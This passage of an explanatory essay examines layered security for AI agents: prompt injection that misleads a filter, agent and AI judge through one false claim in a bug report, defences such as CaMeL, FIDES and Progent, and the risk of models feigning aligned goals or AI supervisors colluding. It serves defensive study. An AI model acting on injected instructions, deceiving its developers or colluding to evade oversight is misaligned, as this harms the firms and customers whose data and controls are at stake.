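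Three of the techniques turned out to be very similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. A variant replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail if:

- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps;
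- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims;
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

The two techniques that can use AI supervisors also share a sixth weakness, because the supervisor and the model might collude. All three techniques are cheap and fit the usual way of training models, so developers have good reasons to use them. But a developer that used all three would still be exposed to all five conditions.

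Dung and Mai found debate and representation engineering to be a more promising combination. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering means finding and altering patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In their table, the only weakness the two clearly share is that training might not carry over safely to new situations. However, it is not known whether debate works in practice or whether developers can combine it with representation engineering.

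This analysis is a set of informed judgements, some of which are shaky. For example, in their table Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AIs, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they accept that it may be prone to both. A list of shared weaknesses is also less informative than a joint miss rate, because two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception but fail to stop different deceptive models. The comparison is better suited to choosing which combinations to study than to estimating how safe any of them is.

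### The argument about monocultures

*CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 paper by Daniel Geer and six other security specialists, made a similar argument about whole economies rather than a single organisation or AI system. Most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, so the same viruses and worms could attack most of them at the same time. This is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field is planted with the same variety. The paper proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry.

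A monoculture can be dangerous even if it does not increase the average number of breaches. If each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the expected number of breaches is ten. If the firms used unrelated products, about ten would be breached in most years. If all the risk came from one flaw in a product they shared, no firm would be breached in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 would be breached in the remaining year. Few countries have enough specialists to help 1,000 firms recover at once.

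The main objections are economic. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, gave several of them in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Running two operating systems costs more and requires more expertise, and one system secured by experts may be safer than two set up by less skilled staff. Two or three products also provide far less variety than a natural population has. Some uniformity is unavoidable because computers need common standards to communicate. Computers with the same operating system also still differ in their settings, updates and firewalls, which is one reason worms do not infect all of them.

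Schneier also pointed out that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its components. This is true if the attacker needs to break only one of them. Suppose two products each have a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are unrelated. The attacker's chance rises from 10% to 19% if breaking either product is enough, but falls to 1% if both must be broken. The booking firm would therefore gain little security by giving half its staff a different operating system, because one infected laptop might be enough to steal the customer records. It could gain a great deal by using a different model for the judge, because an attack has to get past the judge as well as the other layers.

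The economic objections are strongest for a single firm, which pays the full cost of being different but receives only part of the benefit. If it avoids the most popular product, attackers gain slightly less from finding a flaw in that product, which benefits everyone who still uses it. Firms will therefore tend to choose more uniformity than is best for them collectively, which is why Geer and his co-authors wanted governments to act.

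### When AI can find flaws in what everyone shares

AI makes this debate more urgent because it can make flaws easier to find, and flaws in widely used components are the most valuable to attackers. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They report no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

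Cryptographic algorithms are among the most widely shared components. The booking firm might buy its payment system, staff logins and backups from three suppliers and find that all three rely on the same algorithm. A bug in one supplier's program would probably not affect the other two, but a weakness in the algorithm's mathematics would affect every program that uses it correctly. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which also suggests that others with similar models could do so.

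Shared components do have one advantage here, because experts can examine them closely and publish a single replacement for everyone. The post-quantum standards are such a replacement, and both companies announced that they had brought forward their own adoption of the standards to the first half of 2027. But many organisations will then depend on the same new algorithms, which have been in use for less time than the old ones. Some web connections reduce this risk by using both an older method and a post-quantum one to create their keys. The two methods rest on different mathematical problems, and an attacker has to solve both to read the traffic.

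## The case for fixed limits that do not rely on an AI's judgement

An encrypted web connection keeps out anyone who lacks the keys, however persuasive they are. Some security engineers want AI agents to have limits of the same kind. They accept that an AI filter or judge can reduce how often attacks succeed, but they want fixed permissions and rules to bound the damage when the AI is wrong. The argument is easiest to follow if a firm splits its expected loss into three parts:

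expected loss = number of attacks × share that succeed × damage from each success

An AI judge mainly reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, while a fixed limit can reduce the damage from a successful attack. Suppose a booking firm holds 100,000 customer records and its AI agents can read all of them. One missed attack could expose every customer, and a better judge would only make this less likely. If the database gives agents at most 20 records per task and 200 a day, an attacker who fools the judge every time still gets only 200 a day. Stealing all the records would take 500 days, which gives the firm a good chance of detecting the theft through monitoring.

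### Why an attacker differs from chance

An average miss rate is a better guide to accidents than to attacks, because an attacker can search for the gaps in a defence. Suppose the firm tests its filter and judge on 1,000 equally common kinds of attack, and together they always stop 999 and always miss one, a joint miss rate of 0.1%. An attacker who tries the kinds in random order will need about 500 attempts on average to find the one that works, and after that can succeed every time by repeating it.

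If a(x) and b(x) are again the chances that two layers miss attack x, the joint miss rate for accidents is the average of a(x) × b(x). For a patient attacker, it is closer to the largest value of a(x) × b(x), which the average does not reveal. The firm may not notice the attacker searching for that weakness, because an attacker who can buy access to the same models can practise in private. This is why Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, notes that attackers who adapt to a defence have already defeated published AI defences against prompt injection.

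A fixed limit can rule out one kind of harm entirely. If the firm's network refuses every connection to an unapproved address, a bug report cannot cause such a connection, however it is worded. An attacker can still look for a mistake in the rule or in the program that enforces it. But a ten-line rule is easier to check than a language model, because an engineer can read the whole rule, while nobody can check how the model would respond to every possible text.

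### How one document can mislead three layers

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive their instructions and the material they process as a single stream of text. Willison points out that no known method reliably makes a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and treat the rest only as information.

Suppose a bug report contains an instruction to send customer records to an outside address and a false claim that the security team ordered the transfer for an audit. Because of that claim, the filter that screens bug reports lets the report through and the agent prepares the transfer. The judge then checks the report for the reason behind the transfer, finds the same claim, and approves the transfer. All three layers fail because of one false claim, which makes this a common-cause failure.

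Hiding the bug report from the judge removes the attacker's most direct way to influence it, but the judge still reads the command the agent writes, and a misled agent may copy the attacker's words into that command. NCC Group, a security company that tests AI applications, concludes that developers should never use one language model to validate another's output. Judges do stop some attacks, so this conclusion is too strict if it means they are useless, but it is a good reason not to make a judge that reads an attacker's text the last barrier before serious harm.

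### How the limits work

Engineers usually combine four measures. At the booking firm, they would work like this when an agent fixes a fault in the search page:

1. **Least privilege.** The firm gives the agent only the permissions that the task needs. It can read the bug report, edit the search page and run tests, but it cannot open the customer database.
2. **Separating instructions from data.** The firm splits the agent into two models, like the insurer's assistant, so that the model reading the bug report has no tools. The planning model works from the developer's request alone. It can refer to details from the report by a name, such as "faulty page", without ever reading them.
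3. **Tracking where data came from.** An ordinary program labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it. Anything made from two pieces gets the stricter combination of their labels. If developers and support staff may read the bug report, and support staff and managers may read a customer's record, only support staff may read a text that draws on both.
4. **Checking permissions before each tool call.** Another ordinary program compares the labels with the firm's policy. It might allow an email only if the recipient's address came from a trusted source and the recipient may read everything in the message. Otherwise it refuses or asks a person.

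The second measure is not enough without the third and fourth. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, and Google DeepMind later found a flaw in it. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but can replace Bob's address with another. The assistant would then send the document to the wrong person, even though it followed the plan correctly.

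### CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL, published in 2025, to fix that flaw. The planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies the policy at each tool call. If Bob's address came from an untrusted file, the interpreter can stop and ask the user. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but cannot add a new one. The design assumes that the user's own request is honest. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that it also does not inspect the agent's final answer to the user. A summary of a poisoned document could therefore still mislead its reader.

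CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it cannot easily enforce a requirement about the whole plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the plan before the first call. This check can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from the network without approval, or one that would open an incident ticket and never close it.

FIDES, developed at Microsoft, uses similar labels but lets the planning model read trusted data directly and hides only the rest. When the next step depends on something hidden, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, a separate model without tools can answer yes or no, which leaves very little room for an injected instruction. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) showed that FIDES can prevent secret data from flowing directly to people not permitted to read it, though someone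 who watches which tools the agent uses might still infer a little about the data. In tests, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES with its permission checks switched off, and none succeeded with them on.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) works without labels. It uses rules about tools and their inputs, such as one that allows messages only to Alice, and refuses any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether each change would permit anything new. Progent applies changes that only narrow the agent's powers, and guarantees that those powers cannot grow unless a person or a setting approves.

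In their main tests, Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The low attack rate in those tests therefore came from a language model's well-drafted rules, not from the guarantee about expansions. When people reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so a firm could probably review them.

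### The cost in unfinished work

All three research groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) also used it. Its system runs the agent inside an isolated virtual machine and checks every file change and network request at the machine's boundary. When the system blocked everything it could not confirm as safe under its rules, the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks.

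Postponing the doubtful decisions recovered the lost work. An AI judge decides only the cases that the rules leave open, and it can wait for more evidence before doing so. Suppose an agent follows an online guide and installs a small program that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. This could be normal or an attack, so the system holds the change in a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. If the program then tries to send out a secret key, the rules block the request, and the judge can discard the program with much better evidence than it had at first.

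The table shows the results on AgentDojo. The CaMeL row comes from Garby, Gordon and Sands's rerun of the banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). The percentages for FIDES are simple averages over the four kinds of task. The tests used different models and attacks, so the results cannot be used to rank the systems.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
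| CaMeL | None in the completed runs | 38%, against 67% to 71% with its permission checks off |
| FIDES | None, against 152 for an unprotected agent | 50%, against 84% for an unprotected agent |
| Progent | 1.0%, against 39.9% | About the same as an unprotected agent |
| Kairos, strict rules only | About the same as with the judge | 42.7%, against 82.7% |
| Kairos, with an AI judge for doubtful cases | 2.7%, against 47.0% | 85.1%, against 82.7% |

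Banking is a hard test for this approach because the right next step often depends on the data. According to Costa and colleagues, this is true of 44% of the banking tasks but only 5% of the office tasks. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay whatever a bill says, but a strict policy forbids payments based on an untrusted file.

Some of the apparent security also comes from agents that do very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) recorded 5,581 cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but did not complete the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then ended with a message. All those runs used one model, which may not have suited CaMeL. Better models do complete more tasks under fixed limits. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. But no model can complete a task that the policy forbids, so the firm has to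 decide which tasks it is willing to give up.

The Kairos results suggest that rules should decide the clear cases and an AI judge should decide the others, as long as the firm can still undo the outcome. The judge recovered the lost tasks without measurably weakening security, although 2.7% of attacks succeeded with or without the judge.

### Using AI to build layers that contain no AI

AI can also help build safeguards that do not use AI when they run. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude sometimes had to repair bugs first. Such work used to be so slow that experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

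A machine-checked proof begins with a precise statement, such as "no input can make this program read memory that does not belong to it". The AI writes an argument for the statement, and a conventional program checks every step and rejects the proof if the AI has made a mistake. The firm therefore has to trust the checker and the statement, but not the AI. A proof covers every input in its scope, whereas an ordinary test tries only a sample, so proofs are especially valuable against attackers who spend months searching for rare failures.

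These proofs can be narrow in scope. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a program it covers could still return a wrong answer. A proof that the booking firm's database library works correctly would not stop a thief with the administrator's password, or an agent that uses the library to delete the wrong bookings.

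Garby and colleagues applied the method to an agent's harness, the program that calls the model and runs its tools. They had found ways for secret information to escape CaMeL's tracking, partly through surrounding code that CaMeL did not track. Machine-checked proofs rule out this kind of flaw in their own harness. With GPT-5.2 as the model, their agent completed 36 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

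Both successful attacks used the same task, in which the user told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's code had an explicit exception that let it act on that file, because the task is impossible otherwise. The system blocked this attack too when all such exceptions were removed, but one of the models then completed 30 runs instead of 36.

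### Harm that no rule describes

The payment case supports the most common objection to fixed limits, that rules cannot recognise every harmful act. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the example of Lily, who receives some legitimate messages but also features in an attack. A list of approved recipients must either include her and let the attack through, or exclude her and break the legitimate tasks, because a rule about names does not depend on why the agent is writing to her. In that test, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks, but the agent completed only 69.2% of its ordinary work. Yang found that rules can also miss much more when agents take kinds of action that the rule writers did not anticipate.

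A fixed limit can, however, contain harm without identifying it. The booking firm cannot write a rule that separates malicious cancellations from real ones, but it can stop agents from cancelling more than 30 bookings an hour and hold large payments for a day. A limit high enough for a busy weekend still lets a patient attacker do damage slowly. Hourly limits also cannot prevent harm that takes only one action, such as an agent publishing the firm's master password. The firm should keep that password where agents cannot reach it.

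### When the specification is wrong

A wrong specification can pass every check. Suppose the firm's list of approved addresses includes a code-sharing site that its developers use and where anybody can open an account. An attacker opens an account and gets the agent to send the customer records there. The agent has permission to use the site, and the network rule allows the connection. A proof that the network program follows the list exactly would still hold. All these checks depend on the same list, so they fail together when it is wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies.

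A system can fail to meet its specification even when each of its parts meets its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of several agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent included untrusted text in a request to another, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when it protected each agent separately. None succeeded when the agents passed labels along with the data. A 0.2% failure rate would hardly matter if failures were accidental, but an attacker who understood the gap could target it.

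Policies also take work to write and keep up to date. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. AI can draft the policies, but it may miss the same dangers that an AI judge would, making the rule layer less independent. The firm could reduce this risk by having a person write the few rules that protect its most valuable data and having testers attack the finished system.

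### When the enforcement point fails

Fixed limits also concentrate power in the program that enforces them. Hempel and colleagues list three long-standing requirements for such a program: attackers cannot tamper with it, every action passes through it, and it is small enough for people to verify. The second requirement is easy to break by accident. For example, one version of Progent sits between the agent and its outside tools, so it cannot check tools built into the agent.

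Even a program that meets all three requirements is a potential single point of failure. SecureClaw has one trusted component that guards sensitive data and another that carries out approved actions. Ma and Schmid (2026) state in *SecureClaw* that the system's guarantees do not survive a takeover of either component. The two-model design has a similar weakness. NCC Group warns that if an attacker can control anything the trusted planning model reads, the firm is no better off than with one unprotected model. Outages are also a risk, because an enforcement program that fails closed stops every agent when it breaks.

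The best remedy is to put a second limit somewhere else. The booking firm's database could cap the agents' account at 200 records a day, whatever the enforcement program allows, and the network could block unapproved addresses. Each limit would need its own administrator account, so that someone with one stolen password could not remove them all. Someone who took over the enforcement program could then still get only 200 records a day and send them only to approved addresses.

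## The case for fewer and simpler defences

Every limit on the booking firm's agents needs a program to enforce it, someone to administer it and regular updates. Some accident researchers and security engineers worry that such additions can cause more harm than they prevent, so they would rather remove a danger than guard against it. For example, if the coding agents work only with invented customer records, the firm needs no judge to stop them from leaking real ones.

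### Perrow and accidents that nobody foresaw

Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, developed the best-known version of this argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that engineers cannot make some systems safe by adding warnings and safeguards. These systems have two properties:

- **Interactive complexity:** the parts can affect each other in ways that operators do not expect and cannot quickly understand.
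- **Tight coupling:** a change in one part rapidly affects others, so operators have little time to step in.

Perrow thought a system with both properties would sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen. He called this a normal accident because it results from the design of the system. A new safeguard can make such an accident more likely because it adds parts that interact with the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

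The booking firm could have a normal accident even if all its layers worked as designed. Suppose an agent correctly removes 500 duplicate bookings. The monitoring detects a sudden fall in bookings and alerts the agent that handles backups, which restores last night's copy of the database. This erases every booking made since then. When a developer tries to put them back, the rule layer blocks the command because it would overwrite a production database. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that accidents can happen even when no component fails. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder to understand, which can make such accidents more likely.

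Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's criticism of redundancy but think he was too pessimistic, because engineers can also make a system safer by removing a hazard, simplifying the design or loosening the links between parts. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and spaced aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. The booking firm could loosen its own links by restoring backups into a separate copy and having a person compare it with the live system before switching over. That would slow recovery from a real deletion, but it would have prevented this accident.

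Dulac and colleagues also note that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. Backups are similarly useful against failures nobody predicted, so a firm that wants fewer layers should be slow to give up its backups.

### Three ways that extra protection can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which also apply to software.

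**An added component can bring down the whole system.** A plane with more engines is less likely to lose all of them, but more likely to have one that catches fire and destroys the plane. A larger guard force is more likely to include someone who works for the attackers. A security tool with administrator rights poses the same kind of risk at the booking firm. Suppose the firm faces one serious attack a year, and each layer independently misses 10% of attacks. Suppose also that an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of taking over any given layer, and that controlling any one layer is enough to defeat the rest. The table gives the yearly chance of a breach.

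| Layers | Attack gets past every layer | Attacker takes over at least one layer | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With these invented figures, a fourth layer makes the firm less safe, even though the layers' misses are fully independent. But this applies only to powerful layers, so adding a judge that can only refuse actions would not increase the risk in the third column.

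**People may take less care because others are also checking.** Psychologists call this the bystander effect, and Sagan called it social shirking. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. The apparent cause was switches installed upside down, and Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem.

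Suppose the booking firm's human reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes, and the firm adds an AI judge that misses 30%. If the reviewer stays just as careful and the two fail independently, the combined miss rate is 3%. If the reviewer relaxes and misses 20%, the combined rate is 6%, still lower than the original 10%. The judge makes things worse only if the reviewer starts to miss more than a third of the harmful changes that reach them.

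**Operators may take more risks because they feel protected.** Sagan called this overcompensation. The booking firm might decide that, with a judge in place, its agents can also issue refunds. If the judge cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 10% to 3%, but each successful attack does five times as much damage, the expected loss rises by half. This could still be a good decision if the agents' extra work is worth more than the extra loss, but it is a bad one if the firm relied on a miss rate calculated for independent layers when its layers tend to fail together.

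Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in their way, for example by propping open locked doors. Some users of coding agents similarly switched off approval prompts. A layer that workers bypass offers no protection, and it can do harm if managers still count on it.

These arguments show that extra protection can backfire, but not how often it does. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard reduces everyone's individual effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is then most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) found that small changes to these assumptions gave very different results. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's individual effectiveness by 0.85, five guards are 92% effective together. If the multiplier is 0.95, they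 are 99% effective. Bunn also argued that a larger force can make insiders less dangerous, because it has enough people to require two for any critical task.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Only infiltration reduced security on its own, although shirking made the fall worse. Infiltration did so much damage because the guard force outgrew its managers' fixed capacity to supervise it. Ghaffarzadegan therefore recommends expanding supervision along with the force. For the booking firm, this means buying no more tools than its staff can look after. However, the simulation also used invented figures, so it cannot show how many tools that is.

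### Security tools as a way in

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to get in. Every program adds to it, but security tools are especially attractive targets for three reasons:

- **They have high privileges.** A tool that removes malicious programs from every computer needs deep access to all of them.
- **They read hostile input.** A filter has to open suspicious files and messages, so a flaw in the way it reads them gives an attacker a chance to run commands. If the tool uses a language model, an attacker can also try prompt injection.
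- **They need updates.** The firm is exposed until it installs the fix for a known flaw, but a faulty update can also cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024, in what Morris et al. call a normal accident.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, which are flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available. Twenty-one were in security and networking products. Many of the flaws were basic, such as a failure to check input. Fourteen of the 90 were in edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. The true number is probably higher, because most edge devices cannot run the intrusion-detection software used on ordinary computers. The researchers work for Google, which sells security services, but their figures do not favour security products in general.

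France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has no products to sell and reports the same pattern. Its *Panorama de la cybermenace 2024* calls edge and security equipment prime targets. ANSSI's *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026) describes attackers who broke into French government entities using several zero-days in devices made by Ivanti, a supplier of remote-access products. ANSSI's auditors also sometimes find organisations that rely entirely on security products, which the agency considers insufficient. For instance, extra login checks do not help if an attacker controls an employee's computer, because the attacker can use the session the employee has already opened.

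Updates are a growing burden. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, compiles a yearly breach report with data from police forces, incident response firms and others. ASIS International reports that in the 2025 edition, edge devices and remote-access systems made up 22% of the targets when attackers exploited software flaws, up from 3% a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the edge-device flaws during the year, according to SecurityWeek. In the 2026 edition, the median time to fix a flaw completely in software of any kind rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

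Each additional tool increases this exposure. Suppose each of a firm's security products has one exploitable flaw a year, and the firm takes 43 days to fix it. If the flaws appear at unrelated times, a firm with three products has at least one open flaw 31% of the time, and a firm with ten has one 71% of the time. Most products probably do better, but the firm with ten would still be exposed more often than the firm with three.

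None of these sources shows that security products do more harm than good. They count the flaws in these products that attackers exploited, but not the attacks that the products stopped. They also do not compare firms that run many tools with similar firms that run few. That comparison would be the most direct evidence on whether fewer tools are better.

### One platform or many tools

Many firms try to simplify their defences by buying a platform, which combines several security tools from one supplier. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes the appeal in ITWeb's *Countering cyber tool sprawl with security platforms* (2026). About 4,000 suppliers sell security products, and a firm that buys from several has to make the data from their products consistent before it can get a full view of its systems. A platform offers one interface and keeps the data from all its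 tools in one format.

Suppose a thief logs in to the booking firm as a developer, widens an agent's permissions and starts copying customer records. An identity tool might detect an unusual login, an access tool a changed setting and a network tool some extra traffic, but each event could look harmless by itself. A single platform could connect all three and lock the account within seconds, while an analyst searching three separate products might take hours. A platform also has fewer gaps caused by one product misreading another's data.

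A firm that uses one platform for monitoring, identity and response depends on a single supplier for all three. If the platform fails, the firm may be unable to detect an attack, lock the attacker's account or even log in to fix the problem. An attacker who takes over the platform's administrator account could create new logins and silence the alerts about them. *That All-in-One Solution May Cost More Than You Think* (Byrd, 2026) argues that reliability depends on how things fail together, so firms need independent fallbacks.

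A platform is also not necessarily simpler than the tools it replaces, since it may contain as many parts with closer links between them. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, centralising a system makes it less complex but more tightly coupled. Perrow (2011) argued in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* that integrated software is both more complex and more tightly coupled than modular software. Integrated designs are often cheaper and faster to build, but in modular ones, errors are less likely to spread and an intruder who breaks into one module cannot reach the rest as easily. Perrow was writing about operating systems and office software, so the comparison with security platforms is only suggestive.

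People on both sides have something to sell. *Too Many Security Tools?* (eSecurity Planet, 2026), a sponsored article, promotes buying network security from a single supplier. Harie (2026), the technology chief of a data-management company, reports in *A single pane of glass matters for complex security stacks* that businesses are moving from single suppliers to specialised tools. Platform suppliers earn more when a customer replaces other products with theirs, while makers of specialised tools lose those sales. Forrester sells research and advice to technology buyers and suppliers, but Mellen's view was more balanced, since she also warned that platforms are not a silver bullet.

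A small firm with nobody to maintain ten separate tools is probably safer with a platform, as long as it keeps a few things outside it. The booking firm could store its backups with another supplier and keep an emergency administrator account that does not use the platform's login system. It could also get much of the shared context without a platform by copying every tool's records to one searchable store. If that store could not change other systems, an attacker who controlled it could read the records and mislead the analysts, but could not unlock an account or delete a booking.

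### When an extra layer is worth adding

Adding a judge that can only refuse actions cannot increase misses, but only if people and the other layers behave as before. Supporters of fewer defences would therefore add a layer only if its benefits exceed the harm it introduces:

harm that only the new layer prevents > harm from its takeovers, outages and false alarms + harm from changes in how people and other layers behave

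A layer can be independent of the others and use fixed rules, yet still be a bad purchase. For example, a rule-based tool from a separate supplier might catch attacks that every other layer misses but need administrator rights on every computer.

A firm can measure some of these quantities itself. The booking firm could plant harmful changes in a test system and, in a random half of the cases, tell the reviewer that the judge had approved the change. If the reviewer missed 10% of the changes without that information and 15% with it, the reviewer's relaxation would cancel only a small part of the judge's benefit. Bunn recommended similar tests for guards, using mock attackers, but warned that people who know they are being tested may be unusually alert, so the firm should mix the planted changes with ordinary work.

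Takeovers are too rare for one firm to measure. Insurers or governments could instead compare breaches across thousands of similar firms, recording how many security tools each one ran, what privileges the tools had and whether the attacker came in through one of them. If firms that added a privileged tool had fewer breaches in total, including those that began in the tool, that would be strong evidence against this view.

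## Whether separately built AI systems make the same mistakes

The booking firm might have one AI system write its software and a different one check it, hoping they make different mistakes. Researchers can test whether separately built systems do so by giving them the same cases and counting how often they fail together. The best-known experiment of this kind had students write the programs, and researchers have now repeated it with coding agents.

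### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, the practice that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, separately written versions of a program vote on the result. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to turn radar data into 241 true-or-false results, including whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any result differed from that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

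Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. However, at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. Given the individual failure rates, only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Programs from one university also failed on the same inputs as programs from the other, so the students' shared teachers can't explain the result.

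More than one student made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which earlier researchers had already used and corrected.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that a stricter development process would have prevented the shared failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that a NASA-led team had since tested 20 programs, built by a process much closer to the critics' own, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. It added that two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes. Comparing the programs' bugs may therefore lead an engineer to underestimate how often they will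 fail together.

Voting can still help when failures are correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a vote of three of the students' programs failed, on average, 19 times less often than a single program. For the NASA programs, the improvement ranged from about 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the testers simulated.

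### The same task for coding agents

N-version programming remained rare partly because of its cost, but language models have made extra versions much cheaper (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. The study used 23 combinations of coding tool and model, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, and asked each to write the program once in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

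| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | 115.36 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | About 698 | 387.44 |
| Average failures per million inputs, vote of three | About 37 | 130.99 |

The agents' programs failed a little over half as often as the students' programs. But a vote of three agents' programs failed more than three times as often as a vote of three students' programs, because a large share of the agents made the same mistake.

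The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. These programs would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

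The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed together on the same 419 inputs, and that two programs failed together on another ten. A majority vote among three programs fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of them come from the group of 18, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios. Another 46 trios fail because they contain both of the programs that shared the ten failures. The remaining 11,844 trios never failed, as Ron and colleagues reported.

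Voting gave excellent protection against a single bad program but did little about a mistake that more than a third of the programs made. Before voting, that shared mistake caused an average of 157 failures per program and all other mistakes caused 230. After voting, the shared mistake still caused 131, while the others caused fewer than one. Most of the 230 came from one very poor program, which the other two members of any trio could outvote.

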